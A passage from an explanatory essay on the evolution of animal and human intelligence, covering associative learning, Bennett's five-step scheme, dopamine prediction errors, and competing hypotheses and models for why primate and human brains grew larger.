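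Godfrey-Smith thinks that beyond this point, abilities branch instead of stacking up like a tower. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects will choose the larger of a new pair. Stingrays and tortoises can learn by imitation. New Caledonian crows, which are skilled tool users, failed a test of causal reasoning that two-year-old children passed. The test was like watching wind shake fruit from a branch and having to realise that you could shake the branch yourself. Abstraction, imitation, mapping and causal reasoning therefore seem to occur in different combinations and in no fixed order.

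In *The evolution of associative learning* (2010), the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka argue that this kind of learning, which includes classical conditioning and trial and error, helped cause the rapid diversification of animals in the Cambrian. As predators learned where prey hid, selection favoured prey with better hiding places or armour, and it favoured stealthier predators as prey learned the signs of danger. When animals learned to use a new food or habitat, their descendants also faced new selection pressures, so some learned responses could later become innate, as in the Baldwin effect.

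*The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019) distinguishes simple associations from "unlimited associative learning". An animal capable of unlimited associative learning can learn about a new combination of features separately from the individual features, connect events separated in time, build one association on another, and revise what it has learned. The book attributes this ability to most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives. It also treats the ability as a marker of consciousness, which is a more disputed claim.

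The timing is a problem for their theory. Godfrey-Smith estimates that classical conditioning, if it evolved only once among bilaterians, originated about 600 million years ago. Simple conditioning would then have existed for some 60 million years before the Cambrian diversification without causing it. The more elaborate form could still have evolved in the Cambrian, but this is hard to check because fossils do not show what an animal could learn.

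### Bennett's five steps

Max Bennett, an independent researcher, traces a single lineage from the first bilaterians to humans. In *Five Breakthroughs* (2021), he argues that the many changes to the brain at each major stage served one new capability. He compares this to the electrification of houses, where the purpose of a switch or a cable is hard to see until one knows about electricity. He expanded the argument into a book, *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023). Klee's review, *Thoughts on A Brief History of Intelligence*, matches the five levels to a nematode worm, a goldfish, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human.

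| Step | What goes in | What the brain computes | Behaviour it allows | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Good and bad signals from the senses, adjusted for hunger and other needs | Whether the good outweighs the bad | Moving towards food and away from danger | First bilaterians |
| Reinforcing | The animal's present situation, and reward | How far reward differs from expectation | Learning by trial and error, timing, returning to remembered places | First vertebrates |
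| Simulating | A goal, and memories of places and events | What would follow from actions not yet taken | Planning, recalling past events, learning from alternatives | First mammals |
| Mentalizing | The animal's own intentions and knowledge, or another's behaviour | A model of the mind behind them | Preparing for future needs, inferring what others know, learning skills by watching | First primates |
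| Speaking | Words, and an estimate of what the listener knows | Bennett does not commit himself to a mechanism | Language and music | Early humans |

Steering resembles the way a bacterium finds sugar, but neurons can combine several signals into one decision. Suppose a worm's response to the smell of food counts as +3 when it is hungry and +1 when it is full, and its response to uncomfortable heat counts as −2. When it meets both, the worm goes forward if it is hungry and turns away if it is full. Bennett also suggests that dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells release, lingered after the smell had gone and kept the animal searching nearby.

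He places the first brains in these early bilaterians. But *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains* notes that some biologists think brains evolved several times, because many animals with brains have close relatives without them. If they are right, even the first step may have happened more than once.

### Prediction errors and dopamine

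The reinforcing step depends on an animal's ability to learn from rewards that come some time after the actions that led to them. Reinforcement learning offers a method, temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of how much future reward to expect from each state, or situation. As it moves from one state to the next, it calculates an error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next state) − *V*(current state)

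Here *r* is the reward the learner has just received, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means things are going better than expected. The learner then adds a small fraction of δ to *V*(current state), which lowers the value if δ is negative.

Suppose a monkey sometimes sees a light, a drop of juice worth 1 always follows it, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The monkey cannot predict when the light will appear, so we can take the value of waiting as roughly 0. After training, the value of the light is 1.

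| Event | Calculation | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Juice before any training | 1 + 0 − 0 | +1 |
| Light after training | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 | +0.9 |
| Juice after training | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| No juice after the light | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

If a sound regularly came before the light, the sound would gain value too, because the light would now act as a reward itself. Value can spread backwards this way along a chain of events, so an animal can learn from a signal well before any reward arrives.

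Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) reported in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that dopamine neurons in the monkey midbrain behave much like δ. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes how the neurons fired more when juice came unexpectedly. Once a visual signal predicted the juice, they responded to the signal instead, and they fired less than usual if the juice failed to come. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* adds that when a reward is late, firing dips at the expected time and rises when the reward arrives. The neurons match δ less closely when an outcome is worse than expected, because a neuron that is already firing slowly cannot slow down much more.

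These recordings did not identify the circuit that calculates the error. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, used light to activate cells in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, in mice with no training on the task. The cells' activity followed the pattern of light, while the firing of dopamine neurons roughly tracked changes in that activity, rising when it began and falling when it stopped. During steady activity, the dopamine neurons fired slightly below their normal rate, as the formula predicts when γ is less than 1. The circuit therefore seems to compare present value with recent value without having to learn how.

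Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time*, argue that some of the theory's predictions conflict with experiments, and propose a different learning rule. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, so that over a fixed period they learned about as much from a few rewards as from many. In standard versions of the theory, animals learn from each pairing of cue and reward, so more pairings should produce more learning. The results challenge the details of how dopamine drives learning more than the finding that it responds to unexpected reward.

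Bennett's claim about lineage is less secure. Bees and crickets learn by trial and error, so ordinary reinforcement did not arise only in vertebrates. His definition also requires timing and a map of places, but Godfrey-Smith cites experiments in which honeybees found their way home in conditions that ruled out methods simpler than a map. Bennett makes claims only about the human lineage, so he can reply that insects evolved these abilities separately.

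### Planning with a model

Temporal-difference learning is model-free. It stores how good each state or action has been, but not what the action leads to. A model-based learner also stores what follows from each action, so it can simulate sequences of actions without taking them and compare the results.

A rat in a maze can turn left to reach one piece of food or right to reach two. With γ at 0.9, it learns that turning left is worth 0.9 and turning right 1.8. The experimenter then places the rat directly at the end of the right arm, where it finds the food gone. When it starts again from the junction, a model-free rat still turns right, because it has not yet updated the value of that turn. A rat with a model works out that right leads to an empty arm and turns left the first time. Planning takes more effort, though, because there can be many routes to compare. Ten junctions with two choices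 each give 1,024 possible routes.

Bennett attributes this ability to the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. He adopts the theory that each patch of neocortex learns to predict its own input. He proposes that when a mammal is unsure which way to go, a frontal area halts movement and makes the rest of the neocortex generate imagined input, which the older reward circuits evaluate as if it were real. Rats often pause at junctions and look each way. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that during these pauses, cells representing places in the maze could become active in sequence along one arm and then the other.

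The two kinds of learning overlap in rats. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors in a common framework*, found that rats' dopamine neurons also responded to cues that had never come before a reward but whose value the rats could infer. This fits Bennett's idea that older circuits evaluate imagined outcomes, but it means researchers cannot treat dopamine's error signal as a sign of model-free learning alone.

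Bennett proposes that primates mentalize by using newer frontal areas to model the intentions of the older ones. This would let a person buy food for the week without being hungry, or guess what someone else is trying to do. But scrub jays can also store food for a morning when they will be hungry, although the forebrain circuits of birds evolved separately. Bennett calls such convergence the rule in evolution. His sequence may therefore accurately describe how human ancestors acquired these abilities, but it does not show that minds must acquire them in this order.

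### Brain regions that trade off

Abilities can accumulate in sequence without the brain adding a new part for each one, though the two ideas are easily confused. In the 1950s, the neuroscientist Paul MacLean began to develop the theory of the "triune brain", in which newer regions grew over an older emotional core. The core includes much of the limbic system, a group of regions involved in smell, memory and emotion. Popular accounts came to describe this core as a "lizard brain" beneath a rational neocortex.

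In *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026) tested how these regions vary together in 182 mammal species. They first estimated how large each region should be for a given brain size, which they measured by the volume of several central structures. When those structures double in volume, the neocortex typically grows about 2.6-fold and the olfactory system, in which they included the amygdala, about 1.6-fold. They then tested whether species with a larger neocortex than expected had more or less of the other regions than expected.

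Mammals with a larger olfactory system than expected usually had a smaller neocortex than expected. The correlation between these departures from expected size was −0.63, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, tended to be large where the olfactory system was large, with a correlation of +0.46. The nine-banded armadillo, which finds food by smell, has a hippocampus twice the expected size and a neocortex about a third of the expected size. The squirrel monkey, which relies on sight, shows the opposite pattern.

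Imam and colleagues attribute the trade-off to wiring. Vision, touch and hearing benefit from maps in which neighbouring cells handle neighbouring parts of the input, while smell and memory benefit from connections scattered across the whole input. When they arranged the units of trained artificial networks on a flat sheet, the networks for vision, touch and hearing scored 0.86 to 0.90 on a measure of spatial order, and the one for smell scored 0.11. In a simulation of evolution, selection for better smell also enlarged the memory network, although memory did not affect fitness. But they had given the two networks equal shares of the space on one side of a movable boundary, so moving the boundary to enlarge one also enlarged the other. The simulation therefore shows that such a mechanism could work, but not that brains use it.

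The size of the trade-off also depends on the comparison. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* compared monkeys and apes with land carnivores whose medulla, the lowest part of the brain, was the same size. The typical monkey or ape had a hippocampus about 20% larger than expected and an olfactory cortex about 8% smaller, so a primate can evidently have a large neocortex without a small hippocampus.

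These results count against the idea that evolution left an old brain unchanged and added a new one. All vertebrates share the same basic divisions of the brain, and selection has enlarged or reduced them together. The results are compatible with Bennett's order of abilities, because planning could have evolved after reinforcement learning even if no brain region was new. Whether it did cannot be determined from the volume of a region, because what the region computes cannot be inferred from its size.

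### Modules

Neither a tower nor a list of steps explains why human intelligence applies to so many problems. Dennett contrasts human builders with beavers, which appear to build dams through special-purpose routines. When Lars Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, beavers plastered them with mud. Their routine works well as long as the sound of running water comes from a leak.

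Cosmides and Tooby think that the human mind consists largely of a great many specialised mechanisms, or modules. They argue that nobody could use one general rule to learn what counts as success in every area of life. Sharing food with a sibling helps a person's genes but mating with one does not, and nobody lives long enough to discover both facts by counting descendants. They also argue that a general learner would have too many possibilities to consider. With ten options at each of six steps, there are a million sequences, and a module can rule out most of them from the start.

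Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's best-known evidence for specialised mental modules comes from a reasoning puzzle. People see four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and are asked which they must turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. Around three-quarters succeed when the cards describe four drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be old enough. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the improvement to a module for detecting cheats. But in 1995 Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto showed that people also do much better on rules that have nothing to do with cheating, if the wording makes the exceptions relevant. The experiments show that content affects reasoning, but are weaker evidence for a dedicated module.

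### A general factor in animals

By contrast, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik argued in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) that other mammals have some general intelligence too, which would mean that humans extended an existing ability. Most of the evidence they reviewed comes from giving many animals the same battery of tests and looking for a general factor like Spearman's *g*.

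In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 38% of the variation in performance. William Hopkins and colleagues found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees in 2014, and estimated that genetic differences explained about half of the variation in it. But in 2010, Esther Herrmann and colleagues had given a similar battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 young children and found no single factor. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared species instead of individuals in 2011. They used published reports of tool use, innovation and similar behaviour in 62 primate species, and found that one factor accounted for about 65% of the differences among the species.

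The correlations behind these percentages are weak. Even if five tests were unrelated, each factor would account for 20% of the variation, and in a small sample the largest would account for more by chance. If all the tests are equally correlated, Matzel's 38% implies an average correlation of only about 0.23. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations from animal studies and found an average of 0.185. Correlations between human mental tests are usually much higher.

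Even a reliable factor might not reflect intelligence. A mouse may do badly in every maze because it is afraid to explore, or do well because it is hungry. Test batteries often contain few tests, and several may measure much the same skill. People have watched some primates far more than others, which weakens the comparison between species, although Reader and colleagues tried to correct for this. A pattern across species also may not hold among individuals of the same species. Burkart and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show that the factor reflects general intelligence, for instance by checking whether it predicts how well animals solve new problems.

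They also argue that modules and general intelligence can coexist. Some modules develop in much the same way in every member of a species. Others begin as skills that an individual learns slowly and that become fast and automatic with practice, as reading does. An adult's specialised skill therefore does not by itself show that selection built a module for it.

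## Which pressures favoured larger brains

Brains in the human lineage tripled in size over about four million years, reaching about 1.3 kg in a modern woman. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) puts the modern human brain at almost six times the size expected for a mammal of human weight. Biologists have asked whether larger brains helped animals find food, deal with rivals and allies, or attract mates. They have also asked which animals could get enough energy to feed a larger brain.

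### Food

Leaves are easy to find, but fruit trees are scattered and each bears ripe fruit for only part of the year. An animal that remembers where and when fruit ripens wastes less time searching. Nuts, roots and insects inside wood take skill to extract. If such problems favoured larger brains, species that eat foods that are hard to find or extract should have larger brains than relatives that eat easier ones. The anthropologist Katharine Milton compared two monkeys of similar weight that live in the same Panamanian forest. The spider monkey, which eats mostly fruit, has a brain of about 107 g, and the howler monkey, which eats many more leaves, has one of about 50 g.

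A difference in brain size between two species can have many causes, so DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared more than 140 primate species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. After they allowed for body size and ancestry, diet predicted brain size, but group size and their other measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf-eaters of the same weight.

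It is less clear why diet matters. Fruit and meat contain more usable energy than leaves, so a rich diet may have supplied enough energy for a larger brain without making it any more useful, and the correlation would look the same in either case. DeCasien also thinks that foraging, social structure and cognitive ability probably evolved together, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). She and her colleagues suggest in TheScienceBreaker that, in humans, skills for hunting and cooking may have come first and supported the later growth of social skills.

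### Rivals and allies

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed a social explanation in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976). Apes solve difficult problems in laboratories, but the wild gorillas he had watched in Rwanda had plenty of food around them and seemed to need little ingenuity to get it. He concluded that their hardest problems came from other gorillas. He compared social life to chess, where a player has to anticipate the opponent's replies. If clever animals outmanoeuvre their companions and leave more young, the next generation faces cleverer companions, so intelligence remains an advantage. Computer scientists have tried to reproduce this kind of arms race in simulations.

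The anthropologist Robin Dunbar turned this idea into a prediction about group size. A group of five contains 10 pairs of animals, and a group of 50 contains 1,225. A monkey choosing an ally benefits from knowing how its companions get on with each other as well as with itself, so species in larger groups should have larger brains. In 1992, Dunbar tested this on 36 genera of primates, using the neocortex ratio, *C*, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. He found that the typical group size, *N*, fitted the equation

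log₁₀ *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀ *C*

which accounted for 76% of the variation in the logarithm of group size. He found no such relationship with the share of fruit in the diet, as *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* recounts. The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives log₁₀ *N* = 2.17 and a group of 148 people. This is the origin of "Dunbar's number", the claim that a person can keep up about 150 stable relationships.

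Dunbar put the 95% interval around his estimate at about 100 to 231. Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind recalculated it in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (2021), using several data sets and methods that allow for shared ancestry among species. One method gave average groups of 69 to 109 people, with 95% intervals spanning 4 to 520. Another gave 16 to 42 people, with intervals spanning 2 to 336. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit on human group size this way. This is partly because humans lie beyond the rest of the data, since the neocortex ratio for chimpanzees is only about 3.2. The equation is also so steep that it magnifies errors, and a neocortex ratio 10% higher would raise the predicted group size by 38%.

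Dunbar also relies on direct counts of people's social contacts. In 2003, he and Russell Hill found that each household in a British sample sent Christmas cards that reached about 154 people on average. Even if 150 is a good estimate of the size of human social networks, that doesn't show that group size drove the growth of primate brains.

### Mates

In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller compared the human mind to a peacock's tail. Many genes affect the brain, so harmful mutations are likely to impair it. Wit, music and storytelling could therefore help a potential partner judge how many of these mutations someone carries. If people preferred partners who were good at these things, their children would tend to inherit both the talent and the preference.

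On this view, intelligence should be attractive and should accompany other signs of good physical condition. In 2009, Miller and colleagues reported weak correlations, between 0.14 and 0.19, between the intelligence test scores of 425 American veterans and three measures of their semen quality. Good general health could also produce these correlations. In an experiment published by Jiani Chen and colleagues in 2019, female budgerigars that had preferred one of two males shifted towards the other after watching him open food boxes that the favourite could not open.

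The peacock's tail is a male ornament, however, while men and women have similar intelligence. Miller answers that both sexes choose mates carefully in a species where both parents invest in children. The timing of brain growth is harder for him to explain. Animals usually grow ornaments when they are ready to breed, but McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that the human brain stops growing by the age of ten. Children also need a capable brain long before they court anyone. Mate choice might be a better explanation for why people show off their minds than for why they have such large brains.

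### Energy

An animal that would benefit from a larger brain may not be able to supply the energy that brain would need. In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, that human ancestors offset the energy needs of a larger brain by evolving a smaller gut. They estimated that a 65 kg human has about 850 g more brain and 780 g less gut than a typical primate of that weight would have. Gut tissue uses about as much energy per gram as brain tissue, so the smaller gut saved about 9.5 watts, roughly what the extra brain tissue used. Human ancestors could have managed with a smaller gut by eating meat and other rich foods.

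If the trade-off were general, mammals with large brains should have small guts, but Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler found no such pattern across 100 mammal species in 2011. Species with larger brains tended instead to have less body fat. An animal can survive a food shortage by storing fat beforehand or by being clever enough to find other food, and *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* lists this as another possible trade-off. Human ancestors may also have increased their total energy supply. Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported in 2016 that, after adjusting for body size, humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees, roughly twice what the extra brain tissue requires.

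These findings fit the expensive-brain hypothesis. *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs* explains that, under this hypothesis, an animal can support a larger brain either by taking in more energy or by using less on any other demanding organ or activity, including reproduction. For human ancestors, *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* lists several ways of meeting the brain's energy needs: eating meat and food from the shore, cooking, walking efficiently on two legs and getting help from others in feeding children.

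The young face the greatest difficulty, because a growing brain needs energy but is little help in finding food until the animal has practised using it. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, call this the bootstrapping problem and argue that parents solve it by supplying the energy. Ducklings and chicks hatch with well-developed brains and find their own food, while songbirds hatch helpless and their parents feed them. Their argument explains the old puzzle of why birds that hatch helpless have larger brains for their size as adults. In a study of 1,176 bird species, brain size and how long parents provided for their young had evolved together.

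Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, extended the test to fish, amphibians and reptiles, with 2,580 species in all. For a given adult size, species with larger newborns had larger brains among mammals, birds, and sharks and their relatives. In cold-blooded species whose parents abandon the eggs, newborn size and brain size had not evolved together. In a separate sample of 1,059 species, those with warmer bodies also had larger brains, and the effect of newborn size was stronger in warmer animals. These results could explain why even birds and mammals with simple diets and social lives have larger brains than fish with more complicated ones, but not what any of these animals gained from a larger brain.

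### Why comparisons across species disagree

*Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* summarises 44 studies that compare brain size with how animals live. The studies differ in which species they include, what they measure and what they control for, and each of these choices can change the results.

Related species are not independent evidence. If ten monkey species all inherited large brains and a habit of living in large groups from a single ancestor, that combination may have evolved only once, not ten times. Researchers correct for this with a family tree of the species, so revising the tree can change the result.

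When testing whether larger groups favoured larger brains, it is hard to know which variables to control for. Suppose that leaf-eaters live in groups of ten and have 50 g brains, while fruit-eaters of the same body weight live in groups of 30 and have 70 g brains. Group size and brain size are correlated across the whole sample but not among species with the same diet, so a study that controls for diet will find no effect of group size. That result is correct if eating fruit led to both larger groups and larger brains. But if larger groups favoured larger brains, which then enabled the animals to live on fruit, controlling for diet hides a real effect. The same doubt applies to birds. Van Schaik and colleagues report that the link between brain size and group size practically disappeared once researchers controlled for parental provisioning, but they suggest that feeding young and living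 in groups may rely on the same abilities.

The results also depend on which part of the brain researchers measure. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* tested 11 features of primate life. The distance a species travels each day, a sign of how demanding its foraging is, predicted the size of the whole brain and of two frontal regions. Population density, used as a measure of social demands, mattered about as much as travel distance for one frontal region. It mattered much less for the whole brain and had no detectable link to the size of the other region.

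Findings about which pressures favoured larger brains can be unstable. In 2017, Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton analysed two large sets of primate data and found that brain size was associated with diet, home range and activity period, but they found little sign of an effect of group size. The details differed between the two data sets even when the researchers used the same species and variables. In 2019, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind combined six common predictors of primate brain size in every possible way and found that the apparent main cause depended on which predictors they included.

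Later studies have not settled the matter. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that brain size in primates was consistently linked to diet, with some evidence for sociality as well, while in carnivores the best predictor was the size of the home range. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared 1,886 bird species. They found that brain size was linked to how the young develop and how the adults forage, and that the social effects were the opposite of what Dunbar predicted. The evidence for ecology has held up better than the evidence for group size, but group size is a crude measure of social difficulty, since a herd of a thousand animals that ignore each other may be less demanding than a troop of 20 that form alliances.

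Even a reliable correlation between brain size and group size would not show why brains grew. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, note that brains may have grown for some other reason and then made life in large groups possible. McElreath compares the usual method of looking for correlations to studying racing-car design by plotting engine size against weight and shape, whereas an engineer would calculate which combination of parts works best under the laws of physics.

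### A brain with an energy budget

González-Forero and Gardner's model makes that kind of calculation for the human brain. It follows females from birth and divides each body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. It relies on measurements of how much energy these tissues need. A kilogram of brain takes about 313 megajoules a year to maintain, roughly ten times as much as a kilogram of the rest of the body. The parts of the model affect each other as follows:

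1. The brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills for getting food. An adult's skill is proportional to her brain size. With half the brain's energy going to skills, and 50 megajoules a year needed to maintain each terabyte of them, a 1.28 kg brain can hold 0.5 × 313 × 1.28 / 50, or about 4 terabytes.
2. Skill determines her competence, *c*. Against a challenge of difficulty *d*, she succeeds in a share *c*/(*c* + *d*) of attempts. With competence 3 and difficulty 1, she succeeds 75% of the time.
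3. Her energy supply depends on this success rate and on her body size. While she is young, her mother makes up part of any shortfall.
4. After maintaining her tissues, she uses the remaining energy for growth. Her genes determine how she divides it between the tissues at each age.

The program searches for a growth pattern that no mutant can improve on when it lives among females with the existing pattern. González-Forero and Gardner then varied the mix of four types of challenge.

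| Challenge | What the female's skill has to overcome | Usual effect of more such challenges on brain size | Share in the best match to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | A fixed difficulty | Larger | 60% |
| Cooperative | A fixed difficulty, with a partner's help | Smaller | 30% |
| Competition between individuals | A rival's skill | Larger or smaller, depending on how quickly the returns to learning diminish | 0% |
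| Competition between groups | The skill of two rivals, with a partner's help | Smaller | 10% |

Competition differs from foraging because its difficulty changes as rivals evolve. When a female's rivals are as skilled as she is, her success rate is *c*/(*c* + *c*), or one half, however clever they all become. An arms race can therefore leave every female with a larger brain to feed and no more food. In some runs of the model, females then did better by staying small and breeding early, and large brains disappeared.

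Cooperation reduces brain size because a female can rely on her partner. In one version of the model, the joint skill of two partners is the square root of the product of their skills. If both have a skill of 4, their joint skill is 4. If the female improves to 5 and her partner stays at 4, their joint skill rises only to √20, or about 4.47. She supports all of the extra brain tissue but gets less than half of the improvement.

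In the model, ecological challenges enlarged the brain, and social challenges reduced it to human size. Earlier work had found that ecological challenges alone could produce brains and bodies about as large as those of Neanderthals, which were larger than ours. The percentages in the best match (60%, 30% and 10%) therefore do not measure how much each type of challenge contributed to the size of the human brain.

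Human-sized brains also required slowly diminishing returns to learning, so that a young female who already knew a lot could still improve by learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that learning from other people might have this effect, which would fit cultural explanations such as *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018).

The model's support for ecology is weaker than the near-perfect match suggests. Nine of its parameters had no firm estimates, so González-Forero and Gardner chose plausible values that gave a good fit to human growth when all challenges were ecological. This may have biased the results toward the ecological hypothesis. McElreath adds that some results are sensitive to details, such as how skill translates into reproduction, and that the model has no clear implications for other species. The model also treats every social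 challenge as a way of getting energy and assumes a constant death rate, so it leaves out the benefit of an ally who protects an infant from attack. Humphrey's argument depends on benefits of that kind.

### Was the brain itself the target?

The 2018 model could calculate only where evolution would end up. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) also simulated the path. The simulation began with females the size of australopithecines, early hominins with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. It then switched to the mix of challenges and the slowly diminishing returns that had matched modern humans. The adult brain evolved from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg, which took a few million years under the paper's assumptions about how fast mutations spread.

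In this model, a female's fertility depends on her number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, and her chance of survival is constant. Selection therefore acts directly only on follicle number. Brain size evolves because genes that enlarge the brain also lead to more follicles later in life. When González-Forero set the statistical link between brain size and follicle number to zero, brain size did not evolve. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the large brain a possible spandrel, meaning a by-product of selection for something else.

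This sounds like a rejection of every hypothesis about the benefits of intelligence, but it largely reflects how the model defines direct selection. Take a simplified case in which *w* is fitness, *r* is the number of follicles, *b* is brain size, and

*w* = *r*, where *r* = 10 + 2*b*

The formula for fitness does not include *b*, so direct selection on the brain is zero. Yet each extra unit of brain raises fitness by 2, because a larger brain brings in more food, which supports more follicles. By the same definition, a cheetah's speed would be a by-product if it mattered only because it provided energy for producing cubs. González-Forero also calculates total selection, which includes such indirect effects. At the start of the simulation, total selection favours larger brains at every age.

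In González-Forero's model of development, changing only the challenges and the returns to learning produced the approximate brain and body sizes of seven hominin species, although the direct target of selection stayed the same. The results also depended on the starting point. Under the conditions that matched modern humans, brains could disappear if the ancestors had small bodies. He concludes that the model gives a possible explanation for the growth of the human brain but does not establish the actual cause.

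### Survival of individuals and survival of species

A larger brain may also help an animal stay alive, a benefit these models leave out. Daniel Sol and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, reported that adults of bird species with larger brains for their body size die at a lower rate. They attribute this to a cognitive buffer, the ability to respond flexibly when food runs out or a new danger appears. Longer lives could also favour larger brains, because learning benefits an animal more if it lives longer.

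Other evidence suggests that larger brains can help animals survive. Van Schaik and colleagues cite studies in which larger-brained birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians were more likely to survive when people introduced them to new places. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and reported in 2015 that large-brained females, but not males, survived better in artificial streams with a predatory fish. In an earlier experiment, however, the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in wild populations of 18 primate species, with the young of larger-brained species surviving better but those species starting to breed later.

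Klotz accepts that brains can help individuals but measures the value of intelligence by how long species last. He cites a 2016 study by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which found that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters. A population that breeds slowly takes longer to recover from a disaster. Klotz also argues that intelligence has not helped animals through mass extinctions. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, or live in burrows or water. And humans may be the only species that can destroy itself, for example with nuclear weapons.

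The extinction record is weaker evidence than Klotz suggests. He notes that brain size does not appear among the factors in the studies he cites, but it may still matter if researchers have not tested it. He also compares the lifespan of one species with that of whole groups, such as the horseshoe crabs, which have lasted much longer than their individual species. Mammals as a group have lasted some 200 million years.

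Even if Klotz is right about species, intelligence could have evolved through its benefits to individuals, because natural selection does not maximise how long a species lasts. Suppose a gene for a larger brain gives its carriers 5% more surviving offspring, but doubles the species' risk of extinction from 10% to 20% per million years. In a simple model, the gene would rise from 1% of the population to over 99% in about 200 generations, or 4,000 years if a generation lasts 20 years. The added risk of extinction over that period would be less than one in a thousand. But over many millions of years, the higher risk could leave fewer large-brained species in existence.

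## The gap between apes and humans

Chimpanzees use around 20 kinds of tool, including stones for cracking nuts and stems for fishing out termites, while humans build telescopes. Pressures such as difficult foraging may explain why brains grew in the human lineage, but not why the extra size made so much difference. Humans may simply have more of the abilities that apes have, they may have a mental mechanism that apes lack, or most of the difference may lie in knowledge that people receive from earlier generations.

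### A larger primate brain

For decades, textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons, with little evidence. The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a quick way to count them. They dissolved brain tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, then mixed the liquid evenly and counted the nuclei in a small sample. They used a stain that marks neurons to find what share of the nuclei came from neurons. Azevedo (2009) used this method on the brains of four men and found an average of 86 billion neurons.

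Comparisons across species showed that brains scale differently in rodents and primates. As rodent brains gain neurons, the neurons also get larger, so brain size increases faster than the number of neurons. In primates, neurons stay about the same size. Herculano-Houzel's group calculated that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would have a brain of over 45 kg and a body of 109 tonnes. A primate with as many would have a brain of 1.45 kg and a body of 73 kg, which is close to a human. In *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, Herculano-Houzel (2012) therefore concludes that the human brain is an unexceptional primate brain in its structure, with more neurons than any other but packed about as densely.

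Many researchers expect the cerebral cortex to matter most for reasoning, and there humans have a clear lead over these animals:

| Species | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|
| Human | 16 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 3.2 billion |

The ape figures come from Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that an elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement.

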